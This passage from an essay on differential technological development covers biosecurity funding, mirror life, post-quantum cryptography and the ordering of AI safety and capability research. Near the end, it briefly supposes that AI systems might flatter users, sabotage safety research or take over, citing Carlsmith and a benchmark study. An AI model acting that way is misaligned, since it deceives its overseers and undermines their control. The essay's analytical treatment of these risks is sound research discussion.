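Aird tentatively prefers advancing protective developments to blocking dangerous ones, based on the opposition that restrictions provoke, the patchy record of bans and the side effects of each approach. He thinks the record of bans is a reason to demand stronger evidence before restricting research than before funding safety work, though he says his claims need more support than he provides. Sandberg agrees that restrictions provoke more opposition, because researchers resist threatened cuts to their field but welcome new funding. Existing industries can also resist new products.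 Canada prohibited margarine between 1886 and 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied against it, and the makers of a dangerous product might likewise lobby against a safer substitute.

The unilateralist's curse is another reason to prefer protection. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model it by assuming that everyone estimates the value of a project with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each person has a probability p of approving the project, the chance that at least one of N people goes ahead is

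1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table applies this to a harmful project with a true value of −1 and a helpful one with a true value of +1. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1.

| People who can act alone | Harmful project goes ahead | Helpful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 5 | 58% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 97% | Almost 100% |

Protection needs only one person to get it right, but restraint depends on nobody making a mistake. In 1859, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

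The advantage disappears if protection needs everyone's help. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse is reversed when any one person can block a project. Suppose a system for detecting new diseases works only if all five countries in a group join. If its true value is +1 and the countries judge it as in the table, there is a 58% chance that at least one mistakenly refuses. A vaccine that one foundation can pay for is much less vulnerable to this problem.

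People can also reduce the curse by deciding together. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The pause held until a conference in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines. When people can't confer, each should require a larger apparent benefit before acting. If the average project has no net value and true values vary as much as the errors do, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the threshold for apparent benefit should be 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

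They concede that history seems to favour people who acted alone, such as dissidents and whistleblowers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites this concession as support. The historical record may mislead, because people remember brilliant mavericks better than those who caused minor damage. It is also a poor guide to research that could cause extinction, because a society can keep benefiting from mavericks only if it survives all of them.

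### When protection alone is too slow

Rivals may deploy a risky technology without waiting for a protective one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when countries deploy a technology before they have learned how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is not very capable, that country holds back unless it catches up with the leader. This restraint can break down when hostility is high. For example, safety research that takes five years won't help much if a government expects to lose a war within three.

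Slowing down is difficult in a race too. Sandbrink and his co-authors write, in a passage of their paper quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, that delaying a technology may be hard unless one developer or a few coordinating developers are in the lead. Rivals that won't slow down therefore make protection harder, but they also give a country a reason to pursue it, since it can build defences without their permission.

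Protection can also encourage people to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. If better equipment halves the chance of an accident in each experiment but laboratories then run twice as many experiments, the expected number of accidents stays the same. *Notes on risk compensation* explains the reasoning but takes no position on how large the effect is for AI. A funder should check how people are likely to respond before counting the full benefit of a safer procedure.

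Sandberg expects the approach to fail where people see funding as a zero-sum contest. If a research council has a fixed budget, every extra dollar for vaccines comes from another project, and protection loses most of its political advantage. New money avoids this conflict, but a council can't always find any.

Protection may also arrive too late. In the earlier example, a dangerous technique was five years away and a defence against it was fifteen years away. Doubling the speed of work on the defence still left it two and a half years behind. Also delaying the technique by three years would put the defence first, although neither measure would be enough alone.

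*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives another reason to combine slower deployment with work on remedies and institutions. In an extension of its model, such work can make a harmful technology safe over time, but this becomes less likely the more widely people use the technology. Slower deployment therefore gives people more time to make the technology safe and a better chance of succeeding.

But a delay can increase the total risk if little safety work happens during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for slowing AI development, including a ceiling on how much risk developers may run at any moment. When safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's standard estimate, this rule raises the total chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points compared with full speed. The ceiling slows developers so much that they face the risk for much longer.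 For example, a risk of 2% a month for one year adds up to about 22%, while a risk of 1% a month for three years adds up to about 30%. The size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the model represents the safety technology. A government that plans a delay therefore has to fund safety research too.

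## How funders and biosecurity researchers have used the principle

In 2015, the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began trying to turn the principle into a list of grants. It was funding scientific research and work on global catastrophic risks, and Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wanted to know which fields of science would be good to speed up and which would create new dangers.

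### Beckstead's calculation

In *Differential technological development*, Beckstead started from the presumption that economic and technological development is good. He thought people could predict little about how a field such as neuroscience or robotics would affect the distant future, so he looked for considerations strong enough to change the organisation's priorities despite this uncertainty.

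He began with advanced AI, using the simple model that, as mentioned earlier, gave no clear answer. It weighs the preparation time lost if AI arrives sooner against the protection that a safe AI might give against other dangers. At a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, the median participant had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that a safe AI would end those risks. Getting it a year earlier would then remove

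14 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.165 percentage points

of other risk. The speed-up lowers total risk unless the lost year of preparation makes AI itself more dangerous by a larger amount.

Beckstead gave an example in which 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research lost to faster AI would then add 0.125 percentage points of risk, which is less than the risk avoided by getting AI a year sooner, so faster AI would be safer overall. If the same research took only ten years, each lost year would add 0.25 points, and faster AI would be more dangerous. The two effects balance if the research takes about 15 years, but nobody knew how long it would take.

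The answer also depends on how large the other risks are. Tomasik, in a comment on *Differential technological development*, put the risk from AI at close to ten times all other risks combined. By that estimate, a year's speed-up is worthwhile only if it raises the risk from AI by less than 0.12% of its original value, compared with the 2.5% rise in Beckstead's example.

Beckstead had little confidence in the survey, since its participants had probably come to the conference because they were unusually worried. He also knew that the risks would not be spread evenly. If AI were to arrive in 2050 and dangerous nanotechnology in 2060, for example, getting AI sooner would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology. He announced no change to any grant.

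A funder can support AI safety research without deciding whether faster AI development is safer, because the research is useful whether AI comes early or late. Coefficient Giving did so, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) dates its support for the field to 2015. The principle had helped Beckstead choose what to investigate, but there is no sign that his calculation affected any funding.

### Separate budgets for speed and safety

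Matt Clancy, another researcher at the organisation, later asked a similar question about biology. Grants that make scientific institutions more effective should leave people healthier and richer, but they may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. Clancy (2023) built a model to compare the two effects in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

If extinction is impossible, the benefits of science outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill fewer than roughly 0.15% of people a year, or about 12 million at today's population. Clancy took his forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated such risks. About half were subject experts and half were "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting short-term events. Both groups expected far fewer than 12 million deaths a year.

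Once extinction is possible, the answer depends on which group is right and how much the future is worth:

| | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Implied yearly chance of extinction in the dangerous period | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| Faster science does net harm if the long-run future is worth more than | 20,000–100,000 years of today's global welfare | 100–500 years of today's global welfare |

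Clancy thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Those most worried about AI were also much more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests that some people are generally pessimistic. When biosecurity experts forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022, their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one took place.

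If the experts are right, Clancy sees an even chance that faster science could still affect when the danger arrives, because the necessary discoveries may already exist. He sees another even chance that faster science would fail to bring the remedies forward as well. The probability that faster science is not worth the extinction risk is then

25% × 50% × 50% ≈ 6%.

Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance of great harm can outweigh a 94% chance of moderate benefit. He declines to calculate whether it does because he distrusts models so far removed from historical experience. He recommends that funders treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals, and ignore the effect of one on the other except in unusually dangerous fields such as gain-of-function research.

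This is a reasonable way to run an office, but the argument for it has weakened a little. According to Coefficient Giving, subject experts have recently predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. AI is a different subject, but Clancy's evidence about track records was also thin and came partly from other subjects.

Coefficient Giving now has separate funds for the two goals. *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) commits at least $120 million over three years to economic growth and faster science, and doesn't discuss catastrophic risk. *Abundance and Growth* lists housing, clean energy, innovation policy and clinical trials among the fund's interests. At the time of the launch, the organisation valued an average dollar of science funding at about 70 times a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. It wanted each dollar of its own grants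 to be worth about 2,100 times that baseline, so a grant to speed up science had to do about 30 times as much good per dollar as average science funding.

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund is larger than its growth fund. *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, and the team expects to give away more than $100 million in 2026, compared with an average of about $40 million a year for growth. These sums show that the organisation takes protection seriously, but not that it prefers protection to progress in general, since a funder that follows Clancy's advice never has to compare the two directly.

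### Ord's advice to funders

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggested that research funders could write the principle into their calls for proposals and give extra weight to protective technologies, and that scientists could use it to choose between promising projects. Funders would then consider protection alongside other factors without requiring it of every project.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. A funder who accepts those figures should give engineered pandemics more than 300 times as much weight as natural ones, and should favour protection that works against pathogens nobody has seen before. If Clancy's yearly figures held for a century, the chance of extinction would be about 2.3% by the experts' estimate and 0.016% by the superforecasters'. Ord is therefore slightly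 more worried than the experts, and someone who trusts the superforecasters would need much more persuading to accept his ranking.

Many of Ord's practical recommendations concern institutions. He wanted all companies that make DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences, and he complained that the body responsible for the treaty against biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Neither point depends on the idea of differential technological development.

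### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a version of the principle in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argued for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, especially those that people can use without relying on a powerful central authority. He called this "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

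Buterin thought defence was good for freedom as well as safety, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler. One of his examples was Switzerland, where the mountains helped communities resist invaders and stay independent.

His criterion often agrees with risk reduction, but a measure can meet one and fail the other:

| Measure | Reduces catastrophic risk? | Decentralised? |
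|---|---|---|
| Air filters that people can make at home | Yes | Yes |
| International inspections of nuclear plants | Probably | No |
| Private encrypted messaging | Unclear | Yes |

Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk should fund the inspectors, but a follower of d/acc has a reason to hesitate, because inspectors need an authority with the power to enter other people's buildings. Encrypted messaging protects individuals from criminals and governments, but it also protects terrorists planning an attack.

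Decentralisation could still reduce risk in the long run if it makes a permanent world tyranny less likely. Buterin takes that danger seriously, and Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers it. But a tool that makes tyranny less likely may make terrorism more likely, and d/acc provides no way to weigh one risk against the other.

Buterin also allows exceptions. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered stronger measures in case extremely capable AI arrives within a few years, including a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for it. That would require about as much central coordination as anything Bostrom has proposed. d/acc still departs further from Bostrom's use of the principle than Ord's or Coefficient's does, because it would lead a funder to turn down some projects that reduce risk.

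### Two questions about gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a pathogen new abilities, usually to learn how it might become more dangerous to people. The United States paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014 and commissioned a formal assessment of their risks and benefits. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review for the most worrying proposals. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy.

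All of these measures are ways to decide whether an experiment should go ahead. As mentioned earlier, Aird complained that people who consider only this question overlook what else they could do to reduce the risk. In an invented example, an experiment would save 1,000 lives on average by helping vaccine developers, but would cause 900 deaths on average through the chance of an accident. A separate programme to develop a broad vaccine against the same family of viruses would save 600 lives. If the vaccine existed first, an accident would do less harm, so the experiment would cause 300 deaths on average instead of 900, but it would also be less useful and save only 700 lives.

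| Order | Net lives saved by the experiment | Lives saved by the vaccine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment first | 1,000 − 900 = 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Vaccine first | 700 − 300 = 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

A committee that only compares benefits with harms would approve the experiment, since it saves 100 lives. A funder with enough money for one project should choose the vaccine, but ordinary cost-effectiveness is enough to justify that choice. The principle adds the difference between the two rows, which is the 300 more lives saved by doing the same two projects in a better order.

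Sandberg applies the principle by saying he would put effort into broad vaccines, better containment, and safeguards such as weak points that scientists deliberately build into an organism. A broad vaccine can come first only if researchers can develop it without doing the experiment.

Research funders also face pressure to approve dangerous work because someone else will do it anyway. In a passage reproduced in a forum summary also called *Differential technological development*, Bostrom notes that scientists often use this argument against cuts to their field but almost never against increases, although researchers abroad would presumably do the work then too. One explanation is self-interest. Another is that a project may bring a small benefit to the country that pays for it and a larger harm to the whole world. If the harm will happen regardless, each country might as well take the benefit.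 Bostrom gives the example of a scientist who regrets that a new device will soon destroy the world but is glad to have the grant to build it.

Open Philanthropy's grants in this area paid mainly for information and discussion. It recommended $3.33 million for a study of how much biological research could be misused and how risky it is, and $452,545 for an international meeting on how to govern such research. These grants could help regulators decide whether to ban an experiment or what to put ahead of it, since either decision requires knowing how dangerous the experiment is. The principle seems to have had little effect on American policy, though, which has concentrated on whether to allow the research.

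### Masks, clean air, vaccines and DNA orders

The principle leaves a smaller mark when the work is protective to begin with. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, the biosecurity team's 2026 call for applications, divides such work into core priorities and areas that it is much less likely to fund:

| Core priorities | Much less likely to receive funding |
|---|---|
| Masks and other protective equipment | Vaccines and treatments that work against many pathogens |
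| Air filters and disinfectant vapours | Far-ultraviolet light that disinfects occupied rooms |
| Screening of DNA orders | Genetic sequencing to detect new pathogens |
| Governance of mirror life | Rapid, adaptable diagnostic tests |

This ranking is surprising because detection and medical countermeasures both fall outside the core of the call, yet they are two of the four pillars of Coefficient Giving's plan against engineered pandemics. The CEO's letter, published in March 2026, describes the pillars as protective equipment, buildings that resist the spread of disease, detection systems that can find any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. The team may be funding the last two in other ways, or it may think outside applicants can add less there.

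Masks and filters have a large advantage over vaccines because they work before anyone knows what the pathogen is. They also multiply each other's effect. If a respirator lets through one particle in a hundred and the filters in a room remove nine-tenths of the particles, the wearer's exposure falls a thousandfold. Coefficient Giving has supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiles of masks for essential workers, and Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that develops protective equipment, far-ultraviolet light and disinfectant vapours. Its suggestions for new projects include testing household textiles as a substitute for air filters and developing an air-freshener gel that would disinfect a room while people are in it.

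The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The first Covid vaccines took about 326 days. But in August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that arrived fastest in 2020. The department valued the projects at nearly $500 million, almost twice what Coefficient has ever given to biosecurity. A charity that puts protection first can still have much less influence on the order of developments than one government department.

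Screening technology is further along than the rules requiring its use. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA already check their orders voluntarily, but a dishonest customer can look for one that doesn't. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. The presidential order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to replace those rules, and they missed the deadline. In 2026 Coefficient Giving was still looking for people to campaign for enforceable rules in the United States and the European Union. Sandberg adds that the technology also has to improve, because comparing orders with a list of known pathogens will not catch everything.

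It is hard to tell how much the principle contributed to any of this. The call for applications doesn't use the term, and someone with $100 million to spend on preventing pandemics would probably buy masks without it. The team does write that it must make rapid progress "to keep pace with the accelerating risks", which is close to Bostrom's concern with relative speed. The list also fits the principle well, since masks and air filters offer very little help to an attacker. A team that simply wanted better biology might have funded faster laboratory methods, which help both attackers and defenders. But the list's fit with the principle is weak evidence, because ordinary caution would lead to the same list.

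### Mirror life

Most protective programmes try to speed something up. With mirror life, scientists are trying to stop something that doesn't exist yet.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses the same form of each of the main ones. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

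In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome scientist Craig Venter, and Kate Adamala, who had given up her own work towards creating a mirror cell. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away but could cause lethal infections in humans, animals and plants across much of the world. They recommended that nobody create mirror life, and that funders make clear they will not pay for it, unless compelling evidence emerges that it would be safe.

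Scientists have since met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. These are recommendations, not laws. In its call, Coefficient Giving still asks for policy frameworks on mirror biology and for international talks to ensure that mirror life "remains out of reach". It has also supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which works with scientists around the world to coordinate a response.

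Few people defend creating a mirror bacterium, so the main objections are to restricting research that stops short of one. Mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a chemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a complete mirror organism remains a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could block valuable research. "Confronting risks of mirror life", the paper that issued the warning, also supports continued work on mirror molecules. The hard cases are intermediate steps, such as a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, which would be very useful to drug developers but would also remove one of the obstacles to a mirror cell.

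Some scientists also doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food outside a laboratory, or think the danger is too speculative to justify restrictions now. They may be right, but nobody can test this safely with a living mirror bacterium. Heeding the warning would do little harm if it is mistaken. Researchers would lose some possible uses of mirror cells, such as producing drugs more cheaply, but could lift the restriction after further study. If the warning is correct and everyone ignores it, the damage may be irreversible.

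The case fits Bostrom's principle less well than it seems to. He wanted to delay a danger until the defence was ready, but the scientists who issued the warning saw no adequate defence to wait for. Their recommendation is much closer to Joy's relinquishment, limited to one narrow technology. It also has most of the features of bans that succeed: hardly anyone wants the product, only a few highly skilled teams could make it, and scientists raised the alarm before companies had invested much. Its success would therefore not show that people could hold back a profitable technology.

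The principle has probably still had some influence. The scientists could reach their conclusion from the biology alone, but the money for a coordinated response came from Coefficient Giving, a funder that looks for dangerous technologies before they exist. Besides restraint, Coefficient Giving wants masks and air filters that would still be useful if mirror bacteria spread through the environment, although masks would not protect crops and forests. Delaying a dangerous technology while developing defences against it is recognisably Bostrom's approach.

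### Encryption that came before the attack

Sandberg cites new encryption designed to resist quantum computers as a case of protection arriving before the technology it guards against. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the methods that protect most private communication. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers in 2016 to submit methods that could withstand such an attack, and it published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

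Having a defence is not the same as using it. An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once a quantum computer is available. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If

years a secret must last + years needed to switch > years until the quantum computer,

then some secrets will be exposed. Suppose that a hospital has to keep its records private for 15 years, that it needs ten years to replace its systems, and that a quantum computer arrives in 20. The records it sends just before it finishes switching will be readable for the last five years in which they should be private, even though the standard came out 20 years before the machine.

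The arrival date can also move. In 2019 researchers estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take a quantum computer with about 20 million qubits, its basic components. By 2025 one of them, Craig Gidney, had lowered the estimate to below one million. Existing machines are still much too small, but better methods of attack have reduced the size they need to reach.

Governments have therefore set or proposed deadlines. NIST has proposed to phase out the most common vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Britain wants its organisations to switch their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. The US government estimated in 2024 that switching would cost its civilian agencies about $7 billion over ten years.

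Part of the switch has happened quickly. In October 2025 Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, reported that more than half of the human traffic on its network used the new protection against attackers who record messages to decrypt later. Most users probably never noticed, because a few browser makers and network companies turned it on for them. Digital signatures, which prove that a website or a software update is genuine, have lagged well behind. They are less urgent because an attacker can't forge them retroactively, but they involve many more organisations and devices.

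New protections can have flaws. In 2022, researchers took about an hour on an ordinary computer to break one of the methods that NIST was still considering. Many companies now combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

Post-quantum cryptography is the best example of protection arriving first, but the principle seems to have played no part. Cryptographers routinely try to break their own systems and replace whatever looks weak. Banks, governments and technology companies all had secrets to protect and money to spend on protecting them. Shor had also shown exactly which mathematical problems to avoid, so cryptographers could design and test replacements without building a quantum computer. People who work on pandemics rarely have such a well-specified threat or customers so willing to pay.

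## How the principle has been applied to AI

Muehlhauser and Salamon had AI in mind when they extended Bostrom's idea from technology to knowledge. They saw a substantial chance that people would create human-level AI before 2100. They recommended that AI safety research outpace AI capability research, so that people know how to build a safe superhuman system before anyone can build an unsafe one.

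Capability research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, while safety research tries to make them less likely to cause serious harm. Much safety research concerns alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

A single project can advance both risk-reducing and risk-increasing developments. Suppose a dangerous AI system is 36 months away and a reliable way to control it is 48 months away, leaving an exposure window of 12 months. A research project brings the control method six months closer. If it changes nothing else, the window shrinks to six months. If it also brings the dangerous system two months closer, the window is eight months. But if it brings the dangerous system eight months closer, the window grows to 14 months, and the world would have been safer without the project.

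### Faster chips

Bostrom thought faster computer chips would probably make AI more dangerous, because they would bring advanced AI sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built.

He also worried about a "hardware overhang", which *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) explains. Computing power might keep growing for years before anybody writes the software for human-like intelligence. By then there would be a huge amount of cheap hardware to run it on, so copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. Suppose the world's computers could run 1,000 copies today and computing power doubles every two years. If programmers find the right software ten years from now, they can immediately run 32,000 copies.

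According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, a hardware overhang would leave people less time to respond and make it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. It would also give small projects, which are less likely to be careful, a better chance of building such an AI. A sudden leap would have the benefit of making it more likely that a single group ends up able to coordinate the world, and better hardware has already given people the internet. The summary still concludes that more hardware seems bad if future people count as much as those alive now.

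The record since then supports part of this. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that companies had not yet turned into chatbots, and found that ranking them by the computing power used in training gave almost the same order as ranking them by general ability, with a correlation of 96.5%. More hardware does seem to bring capable AI sooner. But the overhang argument assumes that hardware piles up while people wait for a missing idea, whereas developers have used new hardware to build more capable models as it arrived. A milder overhang remains because running a copy of a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a company that has just finished training can run many copies.

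Slower or scarcer chips would improve the order of developments only if safety research depends less on the newest hardware than capability research does. If both depend on it equally, slower or scarcer chips would delay both.

### Training on human preferences

The standard example of research that advances both safety and capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers who worried about safety helped develop the technique, since a safe system has to learn what people want. It also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted money for building more capable ones.

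Ren and colleagues set out the arguments for and against this kind of work. Supporters say that a capable system may do exactly what people ask without doing what they want, so developers must learn to direct such systems as well as make them more capable. Critics reply that people prefer competent answers, so training a model on their preferences makes it more competent. These critics call the result "business alignment" because the preferences that companies care about mostly concern tasks such as writing code and summarising documents.

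Training a model on human preferences can improve both its capability and its safety in the same run. The model learns accuracy when a person prefers a correct medical answer to a polite but wrong one, and restraint when the person prefers a refusal to a correct answer about how to poison a neighbour. Nobody can rerun the past decade without this technique to measure how much it sped up progress in safety and how much in capability.

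### A test for safety benchmarks

Ren and his co-authors wanted to replace such arguments with measurements. They asked whether higher scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare the safety of AI models, reflect anything beyond greater general capability.

Ren and his co-authors collected the results of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and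 −100% means it is reversed. The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

In this table, a higher score always means a safer model:

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
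| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Giving conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak" | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

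"Safetywashing" found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better results on one of these benchmarks and present this as safety progress, which is the practice the title refers to. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical but also more likely to flatter their users.

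One of their examples shows how a formula can cause the confusion. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong). Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

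A high correlation with capabilities suggests that a property will improve anyway as models become more capable, so a safety funder should usually spend the money on something else, even if the property is important. Properties with a negative correlation are more worrying, because they get worse as models become more capable.

The test is less useful for judging a research project. A defence against jailbreaks may do well on a benchmark unrelated to capability and still speed up AI, because a model is easier to sell when it is harder to misuse. The criticism of research on supervising AI also seems too harsh. Researchers in that field use difficult questions to study whether a weak supervisor can get reliable answers from a stronger model. A model's own score on those questions doesn't measure how much the supervision helps, which is what matters in this research.

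Another safeguard is to compare a model only with itself, before and after applying a safety technique. Ren and his co-authors thought this convention was too easy to ignore once a benchmark became popular. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, so a larger model can't explain their results. Several of the failures they studied, including flattery and jailbreaks, resemble the ones that more capability did not fix in 2024. They also rejected any technique that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but they didn't check whether a technique increased capability, which somebody applying the principle would also want to know.

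### Speeding up the protective uses of AI

People can also try to change the order in which uses of AI arrive. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up three groups of applications. Some, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, would help people understand what is coming. Others would help them cooperate, for example by finding compromises in a negotiation or checking that countries keep to a treaty. The rest would address particular dangers by detecting new pathogens, protecting computer systems or automating research on AI safety.

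Companies will eventually build most of the profitable applications, so Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important one forward by decades. Some may arrive only weeks or months sooner. But if AI is improving quickly, a few months may be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the danger it addresses.

The proposal includes several ways to gain those months. Researchers can collect the data that a future model will need to learn the task, or write a benchmark that lets developers measure progress. Programmers can build the surrounding software in advance, so that an application works as soon as a good enough model exists. If the main obstacle is that people won't use a tool, the money may be better spent on simplifying its interface or preparing a government department to adopt it. Forethought suggested that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already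 focus on this, and that the share could later reasonably exceed half.

The applications also have to arrive earlier without bringing the danger forward by as much. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that this is easiest for tools peripheral to AI development. A negotiation tool might speed up AI development by attracting investment, and might also slow it down by drawing talented people away from building more capable models, but both effects are probably small. Automating one field of research is riskier because the same methods may help automate AI research itself. The earlier protection then has to be worth more than the lost preparation time.

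Some of the work may also be wasted, either because a company was about to build the same tool or because a new generation of models makes it obsolete. Forethought therefore favours applications with few customers and work that stays useful across generations of models, such as collecting good data. Some tools could also do harm. Software for coordinating groups could help a small clique seize power, and software that makes promises binding could help someone make a credible threat.

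The appendices also discuss choosing between ways of building AI. For example, a developer might choose a system that works through readable steps over one whose whole behaviour comes from a single training process, because people can inspect the steps more easily. The choice could have lasting effects if later developers build on it. But wealthy companies usually decide which approach becomes dominant, and competing with them would be expensive for a funder.

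### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety*, also published in 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on using AI to keep AI under control. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help researchers build more capable systems, which then help even more. In the other, AI systems that people can already use safely help them learn how to make the next systems safe, which includes aligning those systems, measuring their risks, and holding back development when necessary. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace or restrain the capability loop.

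In his simplest model, the capability frontier is the level of the most capable system a developer has built, and the safety range is the highest level the developer knows how to make safe. Suppose the frontier is at 10 and the safety range reaches 12. If the frontier rises by 10% a month and the safety range by 5%, the frontier passes the safety range after about four months. If AI speeds up only capability research and the safety range stays at 12, the frontier passes it in less than two months. A safety loop that starts in the third month is then too late to prevent the crossing, however fast it runs.

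Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to greatly improve safety but not yet able to overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. His proposal works best if this period exists and lasts long enough, and if people can get useful safety work out of the systems during it. He isn't confident that any of these conditions will hold. AI systems may be able to automate capability research much earlier than safety research. People may also fail to tell good safety research from bad, or the systems may sabotage the research. And any system capable enough to help may already be able to take over.

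Some people find these worries decisive. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Muehlhauser and Salamon worked in 2012, think AI will not be safe and useful for this purpose until people have made radical progress on alignment. He takes them to believe that ordinary humans are unlikely to make that progress, so humanity should pause AI development and first find ways to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith replies that a long global pause is very hard to achieve, so giving up on AI's help now would mean abandoning the most powerful tool available. In a follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that making superintelligence safe may take an enormous amount of work in very little time, and that relying on the alternatives would be unwise.

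A commenter objected that Carlsmith's categories describe the debate about AI better than future AI systems. The commenter also pointed out that each developer has its own frontier and its own safety range. If four companies stay within their safety ranges and a fifth does not, the safety loop has worked for four of the five but may still have failed to prevent a disaster. Carlsmith acknowledged that his essay risked relying too much on the existing debate, and defended the model as a deliberate simplification.

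### Automated safety researchers

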